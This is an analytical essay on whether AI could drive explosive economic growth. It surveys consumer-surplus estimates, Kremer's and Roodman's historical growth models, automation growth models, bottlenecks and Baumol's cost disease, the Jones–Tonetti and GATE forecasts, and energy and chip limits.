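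Official statistics also miss consumer surplus, which is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they actually pay. If someone would pay $30 a month for a chatbot and the subscription costs $20, GDP includes the $20 and leaves out the other $10. If the chatbot is free, the whole $30 is surplus and GDP includes none of it. GDP excludes surplus by design, because it measures purchases at market prices.

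Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated this surplus from surveys of American users. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share of people who accept each amount shows how much users value the tools.

In March 2026, the average user would have needed $124.50 to give up AI for a month, up from $98 in July 2025. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year. Nguyen's latest update, *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the annual figure at $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the increase came from more users.

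This is far more than consumers pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer revenue in 2025. In an earlier calculation quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), two of them put the surplus for 2024 at $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue.

Users differ widely in how much they value AI. In March the median user would have given it up for only about $11 a month, while 12 percent turned down even $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cap everyone's value at $500, which makes their total too low if some people would demand more. The total could also be too high, because the choice was hypothetical and people may ask for more in a survey than they would accept in practice. Nearly half of the users also used AI for work, and some of that value may already appear in GDP through their employers' output.

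Adding this surplus to GDP for AI alone would make AI look unusually valuable, because other products bring consumer surplus too. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025), an economics blog, raises this problem with GDP-B, the broader measure of welfare that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use. GDP-B would ideally cover all goods and services, but collecting the data would take enormous work. A full account would also have to subtract harms that GDP leaves out. Brookings' *Counting AI* lists losses to writers and artists whose work companies use to train models, as well as greater exposure to cyberattacks.

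Even if the estimate is right, the surplus is too small to mean that GDP statistics are missing a boom. The $183 billion is a little over half a percent of US GDP, and the increase of $67 billion in a year is about 0.2 percent.

### The earlier debate about missing growth

Economists had a similar argument about the internet. US productivity growth slowed in the mid-2000s, just as people began to spend hours a day on free online services, and some suspected that the statistics were missing the gains. Individual errors could be large. For example, the official price index for telecommunications overstated inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because it was slow to include mobile phones.

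But as Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge, studies by David Byrne and colleagues in 2016 and by Chad Syverson in 2017 concluded that such errors were too small to explain the slowdown. The errors also did not match how the slowdown varied between countries. As with the uncounted investment in the J-curve, an error that stays the same size barely affects measured growth. The share of output that GDP misses would have to keep rising to hide an acceleration caused by AI, and would have to rise by many percentage points a year to hide explosive growth.

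Korinek and McKelvey accept this lesson for now and don't claim that errors in measuring AI already change the headline figures much. But they worry that AI may eventually differ from earlier technologies. Better chips made workers more productive, and free websites were useful only when someone had time to look at them, so human labour and attention limited how much the economy could gain and how much statisticians could miss. AI might remove that limit by replacing labour instead of complementing it. They expect that AI prices would then fall more slowly and that growth in AI capacity would contribute much more directly to GDP.

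Their reply gives a good reason to think that AI could matter more than the internet did, but a weaker reason to think that GDP would miss its effects. If robots built twice as many houses, the houses would still have prices and appear in the construction figures. Measurement errors would be largest where AI provides something free or hard to compare with what came before, such as medical advice from a chatbot in place of a visit to a doctor. Measured GDP could then fall, because patients would no longer pay for the visit.

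## The view that a small share today is compatible with explosive growth later

AI could account for a small share of GDP today and still cause explosive growth later. People who take this possibility seriously agree that the gains so far are small, and they expect a modest effect on growth as long as AI only helps people with their jobs. They argue that growth accelerated for thousands of years because a larger economy supported more people, who had more ideas, and that the acceleration ended when richer people began to have fewer children. They think AI that could do people's jobs would restart the acceleration, because an economy can build computers and robots much faster than it can raise children.

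### Ideas, output and people

Two factories can't use the same machine at once, but any number of factories can use the same design. The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this difference in 1990. If a country doubled its workers, machines and buildings, it could run a second copy of every factory with its existing designs, and output would double. Twice as many people would also have more new ideas, so output would eventually more than double.

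For most of history, more output also meant more people, because the food supply limited the population. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, gives an example of the resulting loop. Suppose every 100 new ideas, such as better farming methods, allow the population to double. A small population might need 3,000 years to have 100 ideas. The doubled population might need only 1,000 years to have the next 100, and after another doubling, the next 100 might take 300 years.

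Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, expressed the loop in equations. Output is

Y = A p^α

where A is the level of technology, p is the population, and α is less than one because the amount of land is fixed. Kremer assumes that the population grows until income per person is back at the level where births and deaths balance. If α is two thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology then supports about 3 percent more people. He also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. Together, these assumptions give

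growth rate of population = c × p

where c is a constant. This is the hyperbolic equation with b equal to 1, so the growth rate doubles whenever the population doubles.

Kremer tested the prediction against estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990. For each additional billion people, population grew about 0.52 percentage points a year faster. The table compares this linear relationship with the estimates.

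| Year | World population | Growth rate on Kremer's line | Estimated growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 million | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1000 | 265 million | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 2.33% | 1.81% |

The line stays fairly close to the estimates while population growth rises more than thirtyfold. But something other than population could have caused the acceleration, so Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with one another. Around 10,000 BCE, at the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster.

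| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | set to match |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | about 0.001 | 0 | |

By 1500, the regions' technology ranked in the same order as their land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars but were behind the Old World. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The chance of five regions falling in this order by accident is 1 in 120.

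That is good evidence for such a distant period, but it comes from only five regions, which differed in more than size. In the full report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson mentions that Eurasia seems to have started with more plants and animals suitable for farming. Kremer's model also fits the Americas badly, since their population density was more than six times what it predicts.

### The forecast of infinite population in 2026

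In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and extended it into the future. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer says they chose the date "presumably in jest", but the curve fit the past well. A simple hyperbola with the same end date, 200 billion divided by the number of years left, gives 1.6 billion people for 1900 and 3.0 billion for 1960, both close to the true figures. For 2016 it gives about 18 billion, more than twice the true figure.

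Roodman (2020) reports in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968, only eight years after the forecast, and has since fallen by about half. The slowdown came from the demographic transition, not from famine or war. Since about 1880, people in richer countries have had fewer children as their incomes rose, and most of the world has followed. More output now makes people richer instead of more numerous, so it no longer adds many people who could have new ideas.

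Von Foerster's curve had no economic theory behind it and so did not predict this. In Kremer's fuller model, technology eventually improves faster than the population can grow, incomes rise, and people choose smaller families.

Davidson argues that the slowdown supports the theory of the loop. If the loop caused the acceleration, growth should have stopped accelerating soon after the loop broke, and in the richest countries it did. Their output per person has grown at a roughly constant rate since 1900. Davidson thinks the rate stayed constant because exponential growth in the number of researchers offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

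This explanation also implies that growth will slow in this century if the population stops growing and AI doesn't take over research. Davidson thinks there is at least a 25 percent chance, with a central estimate of about 40 percent, that by 2100 growth will have slowed so much that the world economy doubles only every 50 years or so.

But the balance would have to be surprisingly exact. US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7 percent. A rising share of people working in research could have offset the slower population growth for a time. Roodman (2020) argues in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that economists can explain accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. Standard models produce constant growth only if economists assume that something,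 usually technology or population, grows at a constant rate.

### A smooth curve or separate jumps

Roodman repeated the exercise with world output in place of population. His series runs from $1.6 billion at 1990 prices in 10,000 BCE (four million people living on $400 a year each) to about $74 trillion in 2019. He adds random shocks to the hyperbolic equation, so that a plague or an early invention can change the path for centuries. He estimates b at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. Starting from 2019, the median simulated path reaches infinity in 2047, and the median first year of 30 percent growth is 2043.

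He doesn't expect infinite output. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that growth could speed up enormously or the economy could collapse, for example through environmental damage.

The curve fits most of the record well but misses the parts that matter most for a forecast. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than on more than 90 percent of the paths Roodman simulated from earlier data, so the industrial revolution was a sharper break than his model predicts. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. On a smooth hyperbola with b at 0.55 and 21 years left until 2047, the world economy would now be growing by nearly 9 percent a year, but it is growing by about 3.5 percent. The 2047 date therefore deserves little weight unless something restores the loop soon.

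The same history also fits a series of jumps. Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, describes world output over two million years as three periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output multiplied by a few hundred in each period, and grew about a hundred times faster than in the one before. If the next jump were as large, an economy that doubles every 20 years would start doubling about every ten weeks. Hanson says this pattern only "weakly suggests" such a change within a century, and with so few jumps, a stronger conclusion would be hard to defend.

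The early figures are too poor to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates Kremer and many others use, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Kremer tried three other sets of estimates and still found that growth rose with population, though the effect ranged from 0.50 to 0.82 percentage points per billion people. According to Davidson, growth could have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE. Output figures from before 1800 add little independent evidence, because they are mostly population estimates multiplied by an income near subsistence.

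Even the better modern data may not show exponential growth. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that total factor productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year instead of equal percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 percent at first but by only 1 percent once it reaches 200. The yearly gains became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods. If so, percentage growth normally slows, and only rare events speed it up.

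If growth sped up in jumps in the past, another jump could still make it explosive, but the case for AI as the cause is weaker. If the past acceleration came from more people having more ideas, then AI that has ideas is an obvious way to restart it. If it came from a one-time change, such as the shift from farming to industries that need little land, we can infer much less from the past about what AI would do.

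### When machines can do all the work

Ordinary growth models lead to a similar conclusion, so the argument from AI doesn't depend on ancient history. In Davidson's example, a billion excellent new laptops would raise output, but after ten billion, another billion would make almost no difference unless AI systems could use them as well as people do.

In a standard model, output depends on technology A, capital K and labour L:

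Y = A K^(1/3) L^(2/3)

If people invest a share s of output, and a share δ of capital wears out each year, then

growth rate of capital = s × Y/K − δ

Capital grows by 3 percent a year with the figures used earlier (40 cents of output per dollar of capital, 20 percent of output invested and 5 percent of capital wearing out). But with labour fixed, eight times as much capital produces only twice as much output, so each dollar of capital produces less as capital grows. When a dollar of capital produces only 25 cents of output, new investment only replaces what wears out, and growth stops. By then capital has doubled, but output is only 26 percent higher than at the start. If people invested 40 percent of output, it would still stop growing once it was 79 percent higher than at the start. Growth can continue in this model only if technology improves or the number of workers rises.

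Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review they revised in September 2025, show what changes if machines can do everything workers do. In the simplest case,

Y = AK + BL

where A is now what a dollar of machines produces in a year and B is what a worker produces. As machines multiply, the workers' part becomes a tiny share of the total and output is almost exactly AK. Each dollar of machines keeps producing the same amount however many there are, so

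growth rate of output = sA − δ

and growth never runs down. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, although wages themselves may rise or fall.

| Output per dollar of machines per year | Investing 20% of output | Investing 40% of output |
|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 3% | 11% |
| $1.00 | 15% | 35% |
| $1.75 | 30% | 65% |

Even if machines do all the work, growth will therefore be explosive only if they are cheap relative to what they produce. If people invest a fifth of output, a machine has to pay for itself in about seven months for the economy to grow by 30 percent a year.

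Such machines may be possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine a robot that costs $100,000 and replaces workers who earn $50,000 a year. It works almost around the clock, about five times a worker's hours, so it does $250,000 worth of work a year and costs perhaps $25,000 a year to run. It would pay for itself in less than six months, and reinvesting a fifth of what it earns after running costs would increase the number of robots by 45 percent a year.

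They also consider how fast factories could copy themselves. If a factory took two years to copy itself and three quarters of all factories were making copies, the number of factories would grow by 32 percent a year, doubling about every two and a half years.

The robot example probably overstates long-run growth because it values the work at today's wages. As robots became common, the price of their work would fall unless the supply of materials, buildings and everything else they need kept up. Also, no robot can yet do most manual jobs.

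Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar calculation for computing in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. The economy in their model uses labour and ordinary capital, and investors can buy more capital or more AI workers. Even if technology never improves, growth exceeds 30 percent a year when the cost of one AI worker is below s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is again the share of output that people invest.

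The cost estimate assumes that an AI worker needs as much computing as a human brain, with a best guess of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the hardware prices of the time, that came to about $15,000 per worker. The condition then requires investing about 20 percent of output, which is within the normal range for Western countries.

| Cost of an AI worker | Share of output people must invest |
|---|---|
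| $5,000 | 9% |
| $15,000 | 20% |
| $50,000 | 46% |
| $150,000 | 100% |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the guess about the brain. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computing, people would have to invest everything they produced. Cheaper hardware would reduce the investment needed, but AI software could be much less efficient than a brain, which would increase it.

### From fast growth to accelerating growth

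Growth in these examples is fast but constant. It accelerates if technology keeps improving, because a dollar of machines then produces more each year. In the table, output per dollar of machines (A) starts at 40 cents. As before, people invest 20 percent of output (s), and 5 percent of machines wear out each year (δ). Output growth is sA − δ plus the rate at which A improves.

| Year | Growth if A improves 2% a year | Growth if A improves 5% a year |
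|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 8% |
| 14 | 8% | 16% |
| 28 | 11% | 31% |

At 2 percent a year, growth takes about 70 years to approach 30 percent, so the acceleration could be too slow to notice for a long time. People might also save less as they got richer, but Trammell and Korinek calculate that under standard assumptions about saving, the decline would not be fast enough to stop the acceleration.

The model so far assumes that A improves at a fixed rate, whatever the size of the economy. For growth to become hyperbolic, a larger economy has to improve its technology faster, as it did when more output led to a larger population. AI systems that do research could have the same effect, because a larger economy could buy more of them.

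The difficulty of finding new ideas works against accelerating growth. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues which implies that doubling research effort eventually improves technology by only about 25 percent. But that would be enough for growth to accelerate if machines did all the work, including research. Doubling the number of machines would then double output with the old technology and raise it to about 2.5 times its original level with the improved technology. Growth would still accelerate if doubling the machines raised output by only a little more than 60 percent before technology improved.

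Trammell and Korinek find that automating production matters more for growth than automating research. Machines that can build more machines raise growth dramatically even if people still do the research, but automating research alone may not raise it much if people still have to do the other work. An AI that can prove theorems but can't run a factory could therefore have a limited effect on GDP. Whether AI could speed up research on AI itself is a separate question.

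Land and minerals can't multiply as machines do. In Trammell and Korinek's model, a fixed resource that earns 5 percent of income keeps growth from accelerating and holds it at 20 times the rate of technological improvement. The multiple in today's economy is about 1.5. If technology improved by 1 percent a year, growth would rise from 1.5 percent to 20 percent, still below the usual threshold for explosive growth. This assumes that producers can partly replace scarce resources with machines. If they can't, the scarcest resource eventually limits growth. Trammell and Korinek don't expect that soon, because human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the earth as sunlight.

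### Why the effect could stay small until late

In these models, growth rates differ greatly depending on whether AI helps workers or replaces them. Trammell and Korinek express this with the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily machines can replace labour. When it is above one, machines can drive growth on their own. Estimates for today's economy are at or below one, so the number of workers still limits output.

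An AI tool that makes every accountant 30 percent faster raises output once but doesn't lastingly raise its growth rate, because the number of accountants still limits output. On this view, the small gains so far show that AI is still mostly a tool, and they are weak evidence about what would happen if it could do whole jobs.

Trammell and Korinek also describe a case in which firms already know how to make machines that could do all work, but don't buy any because people are cheaper. Suppose an AI system that can do an entire job costs $100,000 a year and a worker costs $80,000. AI workers' share of GDP is zero. If pay rises 2 percent a year and the AI's cost stays the same, firms switch after about 11 years. If the AI's cost halves every year, they switch after about four months. Growth figures would not show in advance which was about to happen.

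In practice the switch would come at different times in different jobs, so AI's share of output would rise over several years. AI could still look unimportant at first. If AI workers produced 1 percent of GDP and their output doubled every year, they would add about 1 percentage point to growth in the first year, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and more than 7 in the fourth. This calculation can't start from AI companies' present sales, though, because those come largely from tools that people use rather than from AI workers.

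Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, thinks this view makes AI sound more unusual than it is. In the debate Asterisk published in 2023, he pointed out that machines had already replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and people who did calculations by hand, while US growth stayed near 2 percent. The computing used to train AI systems had also increased about 100-million-fold in a decade without speeding up growth.

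Tamay Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and needed people to redesign the work around them. He argued that AI that could do everything a person can would take over many tasks at once, and more computing power could improve it without much human ingenuity. Both agreed that explosive growth most likely requires automation to be complete or much faster than in the past. They disagreed about how likely that is, which depends on how much a few remaining human tasks could hold back output.

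People who make this argument expect AI's effect to be small today, but so do people who think it will always be small. Today's figures therefore can't support either view over the other.

### How likely its supporters think it is

Those who have worked through the arguments mostly stop well short of predicting explosive growth.

| Source | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Explosive growth by 2100 | at least 10%, central estimate about 25% |
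| Erdil and Besiroglu | Widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 | about 50% |
| Besiroglu, in Asterisk | At least tenfold faster growth for a decade, if AI can do most or all human tasks | 65% |
| Clancy, in Asterisk | The same | 10–20% |

Davidson's minimum of 10 percent multiplies a chance of more than 30 percent that human-level AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that explosive growth then follows. He wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, so his estimate for the arrival of human-level AI is probably out of date. But even if such AI were certain to arrive in time, his minimum would rise only to about a third. He thinks some of the strongest objections to explosive growth are that extracting raw materials or running experiments could take time that no amount of intelligence would save.

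Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation more seriously than most other objections. Governments could keep growth low by restricting AI, but they would probably have to cooperate worldwide and for a long time, even as training AI became cheaper and the reward for abandoning the restrictions grew.

Trammell and Korinek argue that as long as machines that can do all work are possible at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building. They conclude that a period of rapid growth is likely at some point, "whether or not economic data suggest that it is imminent". They don't give probabilities, and their argument offers little help with timing because it could hold even if rapid growth took a century to arrive.

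Clancy's most general objection to these calculations is that they rely on simplifications that do little harm when growth is near 2 percent, but that nobody has been able to test at 30 percent. He accepts that the models point towards faster growth but doesn't trust their estimates of how much faster. By the end of the debate, Besiroglu had also become less definite, and suggested that a reasonable person could put the chance of explosive growth after human-level AI anywhere from 25 to 75 percent.

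## Whether tasks that AI cannot do would hold growth down

The remaining human tasks, over which Clancy and Besiroglu disagree, are also the main point of disagreement between most economists and people who expect explosive growth. Economists call a task a bottleneck, or weak link, if output still depends on it and AI can't improve it. How much a bottleneck limits growth depends on how well people can manage with less of it, whether the workers AI replaces can help with it, and how fast AI takes over everything else.

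### Two tasks and a ceiling

Suppose the translation agency's staff spend half their hours drafting translations and half checking them, and AI then drafts any number of pages for free. If every page needs one draft and one check, drafts that nobody has time to check are useless. The agency produces twice as much if the drafters can become checkers, and no more than before if they can't.

Usually there is some room for substitution. For example, the agency could have AI write several drafts of each page and compare them, so that each check takes less time. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well this works. With two tasks that each account for half of costs, the standard formula is

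Y = (½X₁^ρ + ½X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of drafting and checking, both 1 at the start. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and

Y = 1 / (0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂)

As drafting (X₁) grows without limit, 0.5/X₁ approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.5, or twice its old level. If the drafters all become checkers, checking (X₂) doubles, and output approaches four times its old level.

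More generally, if AI takes over tasks that made up a share s of costs, the ceiling on output is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)) when the displaced workers do nothing else and (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ)) when they all move to the remaining tasks.

| Elasticity | Half of costs, workers idle | Half of costs, workers move | 95% of costs, workers idle | 95% of costs, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
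| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.61 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 100 | 2,000 |

These multiples assume that all costs are wages, that displaced workers are as good at the new task as the people already doing it, and that nothing else improves. If the elasticity is one or more, there is no ceiling, because enough of the free task can make up for any shortage of the other. When the savings are small, the elasticity hardly matters, and Hulten's theorem gives about the right answer.

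A ceiling on output doesn't by itself keep growth slow. A fourfold rise in output means average growth of 2.8 percent a year over 50 years, 15 percent over ten and 32 percent over five.

### Baumol's cost disease

The two-task formula also shows what happens to spending. The table uses an elasticity of 0.5 and assumes that no workers move.

| Amount of drafting | Total output | Drafting's share of spending |
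|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |

As AI gets better at drafting, an agency spends a smaller share of its budget on drafting, because the price falls faster than the quantity rises. The economist William Baumol described this pattern, now called Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. Farming and manufacturing became far more productive, and their share of GDP shrank, while services that are hard to speed up, such as nursing and teaching, took a growing share. Growth then slows, because a sector's contribution to GDP growth depends on its share of spending. If a sector with 1 percent of spending raises its output by 50 percent in a year, it adds only half a percentage point to GDP growth.

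So AI's share of GDP could be small because AI has succeeded. Computers are a precedent. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of US business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, although a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s.

AI's share could follow the same course, rising while AI spreads to new tasks and falling once it has made them cheap. A falling share would therefore not mean that AI had failed. Coey (2025) argues that cost disease could keep overall growth low while AI transforms large sectors and makes people much better off, so it is more useful to ask how far productivity rises in each sector.

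### Near-complete automation with ordinary growth

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* by Aghion, Jones and Jones, first circulated in 2017, extends the two-task case to a whole economy. Machines do some tasks and people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. When machines take over another task, the workers who did it move to the tasks people still do, so each of those gets more labour.

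"Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" models an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Output per worker eventually grows at that fraction divided by 1 − σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year produces steady growth of 2 percent. In one of the paper's simulations, people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero, but they still earn about two thirds of all income because their work is scarce and what machines make is cheap. An economy could therefore come close to full automation without growth speeding up. Growth depends, in the paper's words, on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

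But the formula doesn't rule out rapid growth. If machines took over 10 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the formula would give growth of 20 percent, provided people invested enough to build the machines. Once machines do every task, growth in the model keeps accelerating as long as technology improves. The conclusion that weak links hold growth down therefore depends on automation being slow or incomplete.

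Aghion and colleagues also give a reason automation might stay incomplete even with a superintelligence. Since the Second World War, computers have become about 100 billion times faster at arithmetic. Power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits how much more they can improve. If output needs both calculation and power, the one that improves more slowly eventually limits growth.

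### Jones and Tonetti's numbers

Jones and Tonetti fit a similar model to US data. To estimate how much work machines do, they had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each was automated in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

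Machines have also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. The model implies that at least 87 percent of TFP growth since 1950 would not have happened if no more tasks had been automated after that year. Better machines alone would not have helped much, because the tasks left to people would have held output back. This estimate relies heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If automation actually proceeded at half the estimated pace, machines' measured advantage in yearly improvement almost disappears.

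In the model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, so even extreme automation raises output only modestly. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, and an unlimited free supply of it would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. Cognitive work accounts for about a third of GDP, and if AI did all of it for free, output would rise by just under a fifth. With an elasticity of 0.5, the gain from automating cognitive work would be 50 percent.

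These one-step figures assume that the displaced workers do nothing else. If they all moved to the remaining jobs instead, doubling the labour there, output would rise by about 48 percent, assuming an elasticity of 0.3 and the same stock of machines and buildings. Many office workers would not do well as electricians or nurses, so the true figure is probably between the one-step figures and 48 percent.

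To project growth, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research as well as production. They consider two cases.

| | Machines improve as in business overall | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
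| If machines can eventually do everything | explosion after 2100 | infinite output before 2060 |

In the slower case, people are only 13 percent richer in 2060 than they would have been at a constant growth rate. The faster case leads to explosive growth, but the growth rate takes more than a decade to reach 10 percent. That rate also starts well above the 2.4 percent by which US output per hour rose over the past year.

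If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls in both cases to about half a percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. In the slower case, needing people for these tasks makes no visible difference for about 75 years, so growth figures could look the same for decades whether or not AI can eventually do every task.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that little in the model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would have a strong incentive to direct research at whatever was holding them back. AI might also help people do the bottleneck tasks faster, but in the model either a machine or a person does each task. And if AI works like an additional worker, investors can increase the supply of labour directly.

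The first objection seems the strongest, because a bottleneck raises the reward for removing it. But a high reward doesn't make every problem solvable, and Coey accepts that such changes are much easier to suggest than to model. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disagrees mainly about timing. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because it expects automation to come sooner.

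### The GATE model

The research group Epoch AI built a model, described in *GATE* (2025), that gives much faster growth even though it includes weak links. The model's economy can spend its output on consumption, ordinary capital, chips, or research into better chips and software. More computing lets AI do more kinds of work and supplies more "digital workers" for each kind. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.61, and workers whose tasks AI takes over move to other tasks.

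In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the model can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI that can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They then added three obstacles to the model: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that AI will ever do more than 30 percent of tasks, and displaced workers can't change jobs. With these obstacles, growth was still 12 percent a year once AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

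In the technical paper's formula, output depends on labour raised to the power 0.65 and capital raised to the power 0.35. If 30 percent of tasks became free and the workers who did them moved to the remaining tasks, labour input would rise about 2.5-fold and output by 80 percent, even with no new buildings or ordinary machines. Spread over three years, that is growth of 22 percent a year. This would be a one-time rise in the level of output, so growth would fall back afterwards unless AI took over more tasks.

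The next table repeats this calculation with Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, with and without workers moving, and at two speeds. At the pace of automation they measured, machines would need about 21 years to take over 30 percent of the remaining human tasks.

| Elasticity | Displaced workers | Total gain in output | Yearly growth over 3 years | Yearly growth over 21 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | move | 80% | 22% | 2.8% |
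| 0.61 | idle | 43% | 13% | 1.7% |
| 0.3 | move | 39% | 12% | 1.6% |
| 0.3 | idle | 10% | 3.4% | 0.5% |

The speed at which workers change tasks matters most here. With a lower elasticity, growth over the three years is still nearly 12 percent if workers can move, but no row gets above 3 percent if they move at the historical pace. The elasticity therefore explains only part of the gap between the two models. Potlogea and Ho also found that much tighter bottlenecks usually did not prevent a large acceleration. The standard versions of both models let workers change tasks, so reallocation doesn't explain the gap either, though it matters a good deal for how realistic each forecast is.

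Growth is fast in GATE because its economy invests so much in AI. A single planner who knows what AI will be able to do invests about $25 trillion in it in 2025 alone, or 24 percent of world output. Jones and Tonetti assume that people invest 20 percent of output in all capital combined. American spending on data centres and their equipment was about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2026, by Furman's figures.

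Potlogea and Ho don't believe their model's dates. In its standard run, growth is 23 percent in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely, and they can't fully explain why actual AI investment is so much lower than in the model. Adding investors' doubts and the lost research benefits lowers the first year's AI investment only to about 15 percent of world output. The model also leaves out robots and the slow spread of technology through firms and, in the other direction, any improvement in technology outside AI. They conclude that people who are nearly certain either way about explosive growth are overconfident. The model is good evidence that weak links alone don't rule out very rapid growth, but only weak evidence that such growth is near.

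### Energy, chips, robots and land

Some bottlenecks are physical. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's review, estimates that the world could use about 1,000 times as much energy as it does now and build on about 100 times as much land. If an economy growing by 30 percent a year needed both in proportion to its output, it would run out of land after about 18 years and energy after about 26. Using land and energy more efficiently would delay both limits. These limits would eventually end explosive growth, but they would allow more than a decade of it.

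Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, but they stress how soon any constant growth rate exhausts even a vast supply. By their figures, energy demand would take about 300 years to match all the sunlight that reaches the earth if it grew by 3 percent a year, and about 60 years at 15 percent. The higher rate comes from the recent growth of data-centre capacity, not all of which is used for AI. Data centres used only about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, so total energy demand would not grow by 15 percent a year until they made up most of it.

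The pace of building new electricity supply is a more immediate limit. If data centres doubled their electricity use every year, they would need 12 percent of the world's 2024 supply after three years and almost all of it after six. Their use has recently grown by about 15 percent a year, a rate at which doubling takes nearly five years. AI could still grow faster than its electricity use if chips and software keep becoming more efficient.

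Chip factories also take time to build. *GATE* cites a study of 635 factories built between 1990 and 2020, which found that they took between 1.6 and 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. The model assumes that 30 percent of chips wear out each year, based on failures in a supercomputer. To double the number of working chips in a year, manufacturers would therefore have to make 1.3 new chips for every one already in use. The model accounts for these constraints by making rapid expansion very expensive. It still produces fast growth, but only with the huge investment described above.

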